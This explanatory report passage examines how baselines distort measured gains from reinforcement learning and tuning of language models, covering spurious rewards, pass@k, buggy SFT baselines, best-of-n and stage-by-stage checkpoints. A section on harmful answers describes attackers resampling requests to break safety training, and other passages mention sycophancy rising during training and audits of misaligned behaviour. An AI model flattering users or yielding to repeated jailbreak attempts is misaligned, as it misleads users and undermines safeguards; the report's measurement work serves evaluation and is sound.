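Here the starting model's score was too low by 14.9 points (a). If the trained model's score was accurate (b = 0), the gain is 6.5 points, and if it was also too low by 14.9 points, the gain is still 21.4. The trained model's score was probably somewhat too low as well, but a b of 14.9 would put this model, which was trained on coin tosses, at 85.7%, which seems unlikely.

The same reader thought 49% was plausible because Qwen's report gives 55.4% with four worked examples. The auditors answered that this figure is for the full MATH dataset, and that two other projects had measured 63.6% and 64.8% on MATH-500. They agreed that testing every model under one setup would be better, but as far as they knew, the papers' tuned models hadn't been released. They then argued only that a higher score from better inference settings makes it doubtful that training improved reasoning.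 The audit is therefore good evidence that the published gains are unreliable, but it doesn't establish the correct size of any of them.

The Spurious Rewards team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, links to released models and reports that the results hold with several prompts. But when the researchers used meaningless placeholder text as the prompt, the untrained model's score rose by 19.4 points to 68.8%, higher than with any standard prompt they tried. Against that baseline, the random-reward model's 70.8% is a gain of only 2 points. A 21-point gain would require a tuned score of 90.2%, far above the 78.5% that correct rewards produced, so the size of the gain almost certainly depends on the prompt, even if its direction doesn't.

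In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without genuinely improving their capability. They and their critics now largely agree on this point.

### Better formatting or more code

One explanation is that training taught the model to put its answers where the program would find them. The format reward gives some support for this, because it raised the score by 13.8 points without checking any mathematics. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, also found that reasoning was noticeably more stable during training when prompts asked for the \boxed{} format already familiar to the pretrained model.

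Shao and colleagues focus more on what they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, the paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0%, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

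If the model had used code for every answer and kept the 60.9% accuracy of its code answers, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, a little over half of the gain from random rewards. This is a rough estimate, because the problems it originally answered in words may suit code less well. The researchers' own breakdown gives a similar share. Averaged across the different rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

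They then tested the explanation directly by forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. As with the "Okay" opening that raised Olmo 3's score, a few fixed words produced much of the gain attributed to reinforcement learning. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 36.2% to 60.4%. The one-example paper in the audit reports a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% for this model, so the Python opening would account for about two thirds of that gain. The opening lowered scores for models without a useful coding habit, with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct falling from 36.8% to 15.2%.

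In another test, the researchers gave no reward to any answer that contained the word "python". The format reward then no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests that the earlier gain depended on code. However, discouraging the model's best method may have lowered its score and hidden a real gain from better formatting. Rewarding wrong solutions raised MATH-500 scores as much with this restriction as without it, so code can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that less repetition in the answers also helped.

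### How a coin toss can change a model

Random rewards should have no consistent effect under GRPO, because the average advantage is zero for every kind of answer. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a part of the algorithm meant to prevent large changes. For each token, GRPO maximises

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A]

A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε was 0.2. Once ρ exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below 0.8, only a positive advantage still has an effect, pushing ρ up. Random pushes cancel out on average within this range, so the net effect is to pull ρ back when it leaves.

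Clipping treats common and rare tokens differently. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before clipping lowered it, which is impossible, so the net effect of clipping can only be to raise it. A token with an old probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Common behaviors therefore tend to become more common, which helps if they lead to right answers, as using Python does for Qwen2.5-Math.

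When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable improvements, though some runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action the model had originally favoured, while an older algorithm, REINFORCE, behaved as expected.

Some researchers doubt that clipping is strong enough to explain the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes a rival account in which the bias from clipping is too small to matter and the gains depend on how strong the model already is. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen et al. (2026) found that clipping under random rewards makes a model more certain of its answers, but that greater certainty alone doesn't improve performance.

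### Test questions seen in pretraining

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data may also have included the test questions. If so, the model may have memorized many answers that a bare prompt doesn't elicit. Any training that makes it recall them will raise the score, and the gain will look like better reasoning.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. This difference is hard to explain unless Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been exposed to the questions, although completing a question doesn't prove that the model had memorised its answer.

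The same paper introduces RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length. On these problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. Random or wrong rewards made training unstable, and reversing the rewards made performance collapse. These results fit the view that bad rewards had raised scores on MATH-500 because the questions were familiar to the model. But RandomCalculation replaces varied mathematical problems with pure arithmetic, where a habit of writing code may help less, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of memory from that of coding.

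In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and correct rewards added 15.3. The 2025 problems appeared after the models' training data ended. On those, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each test has only 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems, and one year's test may simply be harder than the other's.

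Memorised answers are unlikely to be the full explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped using code when they rewrote the surrounding story. Interconnects suggests that Qwen's developers trained the model on questions with the same wording but different numbers, though nobody can confirm this without the training data. A model trained this way could have learned a real method that works mainly on problems resembling the test.

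Chen et al. argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. Neither the tokens nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the instruction must have brought out behaviour that the model already had.

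*Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The dispute matters less for choosing a baseline than it might seem, because a starting model can already have the formatting, coding habits and remembered questions, and a bare score of 49.4% leaves out much of their value.

### Training every model for the test first

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove differences in models' familiarity with the test format by training every model on it before comparing them. They first train each model with GRPO on one problem with a known answer. They then train it on the test questions without the answers, rewarding each attempt whose answer matches the most common answer among the model's 32 attempts at that question.

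In the scores reported by the original papers, tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the pretrained model by an average of 27.07 points. After this preparation, the lead almost vanished, and the pretrained model beat several of the tuned ones. The results were similar for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Test | Starting model, before and after preparation | Tuned model, before and after preparation | Tuned model's lead, before and after |
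|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.6 → 40.5 | 50.0 → 46.3 | 49.4 → 5.75 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.1 → 9.6 | 14.7 → 12.5 | 14.6 → 2.94 |

A score of 0.6% can hardly measure a model's mathematical ability if a little training without reference answers raises it to 40.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a much stronger model's solutions, kept a consistent lead.

Because the models were trained on test questions, the researchers checked for overfitting by preparing models on half of MATH-500 and testing them on the other half. The scores were nearly the same. The choice of the first practice problem changed the results by less than one point. In an earlier version that used supervised fine-tuning for preparation, the choice of training data changed the score by more than 16 points.

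Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning, but their results support a weaker claim. The preparation is itself reinforcement learning, and in *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding the most common answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 27.1 points. If the original tuning and the preparation both teach the same useful skill, the gap between the starting and tuned models will close even though the skill is real. The original scores also came from different papers with their own evaluation setups, so testing all models the same way may explain part of the narrowing.

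The method is also limited because majority voting works poorly for computer code, where two correct programs can look completely different. Conversations would presumably have the same problem. The method's first step can be essential. On a test of hospital diagnoses, a model that skipped this step learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time.

### Software bugs in the supervised baseline

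Some starting scores are too low because the model itself is worse than it should be. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found this problem in research on mixed-policy methods, which combine imitation of expert solutions with reinforcement learning instead of doing one after the other. Several papers had reported that these methods beat both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone and the standard sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

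Two bugs had weakened the supervised models. To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into pieces, adds up the weight changes computed from each piece, and then updates the model. In September 2024, developers introduced a bug into DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, that made one of its memory-saving modes use only the first piece's changes in the update.

The second bug, in a program called OpenRLHF, gave every piece equal weight regardless of its length. Suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average error of 2.0, and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 1.0. The average over all 1,000 tokens is 1.1, but the program would calculate 1.5, so tokens in short pieces would influence training too much.

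The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each bug fixed separately and then with both fixed. The scores are averages over six tests, five of them in mathematics.

| SFT version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate software without either bug | 53.8 |

The last two rows agree, which is strong evidence that the fixes were right. Together, the bugs lowered the SFT score by 5.7 points, slightly more than the 5.1 points that reinforcement learning added to a correctly trained model on the same tests. Comparing the final model's score with the faulty SFT score would have shown a gain of 10.6 points, about twice the real one.

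The DeepSpeed bug affected only the supervised baselines in the published comparisons, because the mixed-policy methods ran on different software. The baseline for one of those methods, SRFT, was also weak because its developers trained their supervised model with a learning rate ten times lower than the other teams used. With better settings for that model, SRFT's lead over SFT fell from 6.2 points to 2.1.

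On six mathematics tests, correctly trained SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the five mixed-policy methods. With 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, the average was still 55.6. But on three tests of science and general knowledge, SRFT led by 62.5 to 59.9. With Llama-3.1-8B, SFT followed by reinforcement learning had a much larger lead, 43.7 to 21.5, but the best competing method's score was taken from its own paper and obtained with a simpler prompt, so training may not explain the whole difference.

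Limozin and colleagues don't rule out that mixed-policy training could improve a properly trained SFT model, since none of the papers tested this. They also couldn't confirm the exact software settings behind two of the five methods. But the bugs were in general-purpose training software, so the problem may extend beyond mathematics. Any reported gain over an SFT model trained with the affected settings since September 2024 could be overstated, including gains in helpfulness or safety. A better prompt or answer parser would not reveal the error.

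## Giving the starting model the same number of attempts

A good prompt or several attempts at the same problem can raise a starting model's score without any training. With enough attempts, many starting models solve about as many mathematics problems as their RL-tuned versions, and sometimes more. Researchers disagree about whether this means reinforcement learning taught the models nothing new.

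### How pass@k works

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Evaluators don't know p. They sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k answers from the n would include at least one correct answer:

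pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Using c/n as p in the first formula would give 0.44. The estimator is unbiased, but this shortcut gives too low a value on average. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

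On a hypothetical test with two problems, the starting model solves each problem 10% of the time. The tuned model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Training made this model far more reliable on one problem, but it no longer solves the other. Readers need both rows to see this, because the top row shows only the gain and the bottom row only the loss.

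### Starting models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared starting models with their RL-tuned versions at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they tested pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six problem sets, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. For programming and for mathematics with images, they used starting models that had already been tuned in other ways, because reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model tends to be unstable on such tasks. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

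The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32B starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7B starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the tuned version solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new reasoning abilities. Two further checks support this conclusion. In the first, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts, so the test can detect new ability. In the second, they raised the tuned model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the starting model's. This helped slightly, but the tuned model still fell behind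 the starting model.

Their most controlled experiment gave a more mixed result. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and tested the resulting models on Omni-MATH problems like those used in training, and on MATH-500. The table shows three of the algorithms, with GRPO at two stages of training.

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
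|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The paper's abstract claims that starting models score higher when k is large. At 256 attempts, however, the models trained with all six algorithms were slightly ahead of the starting model on MATH-500, and three of the six were slightly ahead on Omni-MATH. The starting model may overtake them at larger k. One percentage point on MATH-500 is only five problems, so it is safer to call most of these results ties.

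The table is better evidence of how much the gain shrinks. On MATH-500, GRPO's lead after 150 steps falls from 40 points at one attempt to 1 point at 256. Some of the 40 points may come from the starting model's badly formatted answers, which lower its score at one attempt but matter less when only one of 256 answers has to be readable. The clearest loss came after 450 steps, when the GRPO model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH test problems than the starting model.

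### Lucky guesses and longer training

A model that makes hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer on about 64% of problems.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, with easily guessed problems removed, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain all the correct answers, though the samples are small.

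*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to more solutions. (This is a different team from the one that studied how RLHF misleads evaluators.) Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters checked each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its tuned version, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the tuned model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. There was little difference on MATH-500 and no improvement on Minerva.

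This is the strongest reply to Yue and colleagues on mathematics, particularly because the AIME 2025 problems are newer than the starting model. But it depends on the checker's accuracy. A checker that wrongly approves 1% of flawed solutions would pass at least one of 100 lucky guesses 63% of the time, which would favour the starting model. A checker that rejects valid but clumsy reasoning would instead favour the tuned model. Wen and colleagues inspected some of the rejected solutions by hand and agreed with the checker.

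Luck matters much less in programming, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an RL-tuned model, stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Yue and colleagues had tested other pairs of models on the same benchmark and seen the starting models overtake the tuned ones. The outcome evidently depends on how the developers ran the training, so neither result holds for RLVR in general.

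Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Wen and colleagues summarise work by a team that suspected earlier experiments covered only one subject and stopped before the model could really explore. That team detected new kinds of reasoning after reinforcement learning, but also acknowledged a drop in pass@k. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also cites a finding that tuned models can produce solutions absent from the starting model. More training steps alone are not enough, since they made coverage worse in the GRPO run above.

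### Evidence from 2026

Most of the newer mathematics results are closer to Yue and colleagues' view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and a single randomly sampled attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. It had failed them only when it always chose its most likely token, so part of the apparent gain came from how the researchers selected the problems. They conclude that short training mostly teaches format, while longer training modestly improves reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports a run that raised the score at one attempt by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three.

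A small net change in how many problems a model solves can hide larger changes in which ones it solves. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a 1.5B model made 256 attempts at each problem before ordinary GRPO and another 256 after. Averaged over five tests, it solved 6.3% of all problems only before training and 5.4% only afterwards. Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, one run of 256 attempts will succeed and another will fail nearly half the time.

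Rare solutions may disappear because training seldom encounters them. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, and Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that updates from other problems make the model more likely to give its usual answers. The argument is plausible, but the experiments add little support. The scores for the starting model and one GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so they are not independent evidence. Zhou also reports more lost problems in a hard subset (654) than in the full set that contains it (201).

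*Select and Improve* (2026) tested the same idea with models whose earlier training the researchers controlled. Each model first learned from supervised examples to reason forwards, backwards or both ways. During reinforcement learning, the model that knew both methods learned to choose the suitable one, but models that knew only one never learned the other. These single-method models learned to apply their method to longer problems than before, which some people would call a new ability.

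Training can go beyond the starting model when it includes outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They did this three times. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. Because the gain includes the effect of imitating a teacher, isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require a baseline trained on the same teacher solutions.

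Tool use may be another exception. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave both models the same limits on the number of attempts and the rounds of searching in each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search a small collection of text. Some questions needed two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds, the starting model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the tuned model solved 81. Both models levelled off after two rounds, so more searching would probably not have closed the gap. With one attempt, the tuned model did slightly worse than the starting model (33.5% against 36.3%), the opposite of the usual pattern.

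Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do, but the evidence is weak. The tuned model solved five questions that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues themselves also attribute the gain to better use of strategies the starting model already had.

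The dispute is therefore narrower than it was in 2025. In mathematics, ordinary RLVR raises scores substantially when the model gets one attempt at each problem, but changes them only slightly, up or down, when it gets a few hundred. The more likely examples of new ability come from programming, tool use and stricter checks of reasoning.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If a task takes 20 steps and the starting model gets each step right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 99%, the model will complete the task 82% of the time. In a test with 256 attempts, this would look like a new ability, even though the starting model could already do every step. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with astronomically many attempts even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution,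 so "already in the model" means little without a realistic limit on the number of attempts.

### Best-of-n as a baseline for preference tuning

Pass@k requires a way to recognise a correct answer, which is seldom available for questions about helpfulness. The equivalent for preference tuning is best-of-n, in which the SFT model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, without any change to the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes best-of-n as a common baseline for RLHF. Singhal and colleagues' "longest of eight" was a crude version that used length as the reward.

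Picking the best answer also moves the output away from the SFT model's usual answers. The KL distance is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, rank all possible answers by reward from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A random answer is equally likely to have any rank u. For the best of n answers, rank u becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely, because the other n − 1 answers must all rank lower. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers. That logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n, so the KL distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

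Researchers had often treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most make it always give the better one, so the distance never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close when n is moderate and the model hardly ever writes the same answer twice.

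If the reward model is also the judge, best-of-n can win up to n/(n + 1) of its comparisons with the SFT model, or 94% for n = 16, because one new answer from the SFT model has a 1 in n + 1 chance of beating all n others. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), no other method could beat best-of-n by even one percentage point at the same KL distance. People would probably prefer the best-of-16 answers less than 94% of the time, since the reward model only approximates their preferences.

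*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n. A "gold" reward model stood in for people, and both methods optimised an imperfect imitation of it. At equal KL distance, reinforcement learning had improved less than best-of-n. It also moved further before higher imitation scores began to mean lower gold scores. But at equal imitation scores, the two methods had similar gold scores. Reinforcement learning therefore looks worse when the methods are compared at equal KL distance than at equal imitation score. Beirami and colleagues cite this experiment and two later ones as evidence that best-of-n can offer a better trade-off between win rate and KL distance.

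Neither comparison includes the computation needed to write 16 answers to every request. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 5.2 × 10²¹ operations. A model with 175 billion parameters uses about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so 15 extra answers of 300 tokens each would use about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. As a rough estimate, best-of-16 would therefore have used more computation than the tuning after about 3.3 million requests. This estimate leaves out scoring the answers. It also leaves out training the reward model and collecting its labels, which are the same for both methods.

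### Choosing the number of attempts

To test whether training added an ability, evaluators should give both models the same large number of attempts. They should report the whole curve of success rate against number of attempts, because a single point can't show where the two models' curves cross. To measure what a user will receive, they should compare the models on one attempt each, since most users see a single answer and can't pick the correct one out of 256.

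A programming tool that runs a project's tests can try several solutions and keep one that passes, so pass@k is close to the success rate its users see if k is the number of attempts the tool makes. If a product has only a reward model to choose between answers, best-of-n is more realistic, because pass@k assumes that a correct answer is always picked if there is one.

A tuned model may write longer answers than the starting model and so use more compute in the same number of attempts. If the tuned model averages 3,000 tokens per answer and the starting model 1,000, then 32 attempts by the tuned model use as many tokens as 96 by the starting model. An evaluator who wants to compare the models at equal compute should give both the same total number of tokens.

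Comparing the tuned model's score on one attempt with the starting model's score on many also measures how much room for improvement remains. In the experiment with six algorithms, this gap was still more than 40 points on Omni-MATH, so even training that only brings out existing abilities could improve these models a great deal.

### Harmful answers in many attempts

For safety, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries can matter more than the average rate of harmful answers, because an attacker can repeat a request until it works. Beirami and colleagues note that researchers have used best-of-n effectively to break models' safety training.

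Tuning can lower the average rate of harmful answers but make an attacker who keeps retrying more likely to get one. Suppose a starting model always gives a harmful answer to 2% of a set of dangerous requests and never to the rest. Its average rate is 2%, and repeating the requests doesn't change that. A tuned model gives a harmful answer to each request on 0.5% of attempts. Its average is four times lower, but an attacker who tries each request 100 times will succeed on 39% of them, because 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 0.39. Real attackers also reword their requests, so a test that repeats the same prompt may understate the risk.

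Low rates of harmful answers are hard to rule out by sampling. If an evaluator sees no harmful answers in 256 attempts at one request, the estimator gives zero for every k up to 256. But the true rate could be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 69% of the time.

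## What developers publish about each training stage

Outsiders can give a starting model a better prompt or more attempts only if they have that model. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes copies of its Olmo models from every stage of training, so outsiders can find out which stage changed a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety reports that mostly compare a new product with earlier ones. Outsiders usually learn only that the new GPT or Claude model behaves differently from the old one.

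### Olmo and Tülu, stage by stage

According to *Tulu 3* (2024), most successful tuned models of the time came with little information about their training data, code or recipes. Ai2 released all of these for Tülu 3, along with checkpoints from after SFT, after preference tuning with DPO, and after RLVR. But Ai2 started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data was not public.

Olmo 3, from November 2025, made that part public too. *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, by cameronrwolfe, describes how Ai2 made the pretrained model in three steps (general pretraining, mid-training on targeted data, and an extension to longer texts) and then applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. "The pretrained model" could therefore mean any of three checkpoints. Sycophancy rose sharply in Olmo 3 7B during mid-training, so an evaluator who used the checkpoint from before mid-training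 as the baseline would count that rise as an effect of tuning.

In the opinion test that Yang and colleagues ran on both families, agreement with the user rose by between 21 and 22 points from the pretrained to the final model in each. RLVR accounts for more than half of that rise in Olmo 3 but only about 7% of it in Tülu 3, a difference that only the intermediate checkpoints reveal. A team that wanted less sycophantic models would therefore have to look at different stages in each family.

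For reasoning and instruction following, the most direct evidence about the reinforcement-learning stage comes from Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which Ai2 made by extending Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs. Data Phoenix reports gains of over 5 points on AIME mathematics problems, 4 points on ZebraLogic logic puzzles and more than 20 points on IFBench, which tests instruction following. The baseline is the same run stopped earlier, so both models share the same pretraining, SFT and preference tuning. The AIME gain is the least certain, since 5 points on one year's test is only one or two problems.

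The extra training took about 113,000 GPU-hours. *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary* gives roughly nine days on 1,024 GPUs, or about 221,000 GPU-hours, for all the original tuning stages of the 32B model. If the GPUs were comparable, Ai2 increased its tuning compute by about half to get these gains. A developer could reasonably ask what the same extra compute would have achieved in an earlier stage.

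### A run that skips the earlier stages

Ai2 also trained RL-Zero versions, which start reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. It did separate runs for mathematics, code, precise instruction following and a general mixture. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the Olmo team, calls them controlled experiments for researchers.

Runs that skip the earlier tuning are useful because the gain measured for each stage depends on the order of the stages. Suppose a pretrained model scores 40 on some test, the version after SFT and DPO scores 70, and the final version scores 75. Reinforcement learning seems to add 5 points. If a run with the same reinforcement learning but no earlier tuning scores 65, reinforcement learning adds 25 points when it comes first. Both figures are correct, and the 20-point difference is improvement that either the earlier tuning or reinforcement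 learning can produce. In the usual order, all 20 points count toward the earlier stages because those come first.

RL-Zero also reduces the influence of other models' outputs on the comparison. According to Interconnects, Ai2's main recipes train Olmo on the outputs of various leading models, some of them closed. Those models had themselves been tuned, possibly with reinforcement learning, so a gain at the SFT stage may partly come from another developer's reinforcement learning. RL-Zero avoids most of this effect by starting from the pretrained model, but some may remain because Olmo's mid-training data also contain computer-generated reasoning.

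Another reason for the runs is that their pretraining data are public. *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary* points out that other developers who release their models' weights have kept the pretraining data private, which limits research on reinforcement learning. In the dispute over random rewards, nobody outside Alibaba could check whether Qwen's developers had trained it on the test questions. Researchers can search Olmo's training data for test questions. They can also trace where a behaviour came from, as Wang and colleagues did with the "Okay" opening.

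Researchers who have the pretrained checkpoint must still decide how to test it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which examines how alike models' answers are, compares all four stages of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B on 263 prompts. The pretrained models were unstable when they answered questions directly, so the researchers put three worked examples in the prompt. Because models pick up formatting as well as content from examples, the researchers ran the pretrained models twice, once with lists and emphasis left in the examples and once with them removed.

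This gives two baselines from one set of weights. If an SFT model answers differently from the plain version but not from the formatted version, SFT probably changed little beyond the formatting. A single prompted baseline could not separate the effect of formatting from the other effects of SFT.

*Introducing Olmicro* describes five pretrained language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 released these models, its newest, on 30 November 2026. They can't be used to measure tuning, but they are useful for experiments that start during pretraining. Ai2 suggests that researchers branch from a checkpoint partway through pretraining and try a different recipe under matched conditions, which would give them a baseline that differs from the new model in only one respect.

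### Safety reports that start from the last product

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier models, usually GPT-5.6 Sol. It has no results for a pretrained, SFT or helpful-only version. Developers tune a helpful-only version to be useful without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The overview also gives no margins of error.

Anthropic's system cards are much longer and compare more models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The two are the same model with different safeguards, strict for the general public and looser for organisations Anthropic has vetted. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. The table shows some of the comparisons in the developers' own summaries.

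| New model | Measure | Compared with | Result | Helpful-only version? | Margin of error in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Flags for higher-severity misbehaviour in simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | About half as many | No | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Evidence of wrongdoing in its written reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol | Less likely to appear | No | None |
| Mythos 5.1 | Misaligned behaviour in an automated audit | Opus 5 | Slightly worse | No | None |
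| Mythos 5.1 | The same audit | Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 | Better | No | None |
| Mythos 5.1 | Net accuracy on factual questions | Mythos 5 | Slightly lower | No | Within error bars |
| Opus 5.5 | Harmless answers to single harmful requests | Opus 5 | Slightly lower | No | None |
| Opus 5.5 | Election integrity | Opus 5 | Slightly lower | No | Within the margin of error |
| Opus 5.5 | Ability to run a covert influence campaign | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Above the first, slightly below the second | Yes | None |

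Whether Mythos 5.1's audit shows an improvement in alignment depends on the baseline. The model was better aligned than the previous Mythos but worse than a model Anthropic had released in July. Anthropic reported both comparisons. In a summary with room for only one, the obvious baseline would be the previous Mythos, because it has the same name, but that comparison gives the more flattering result.

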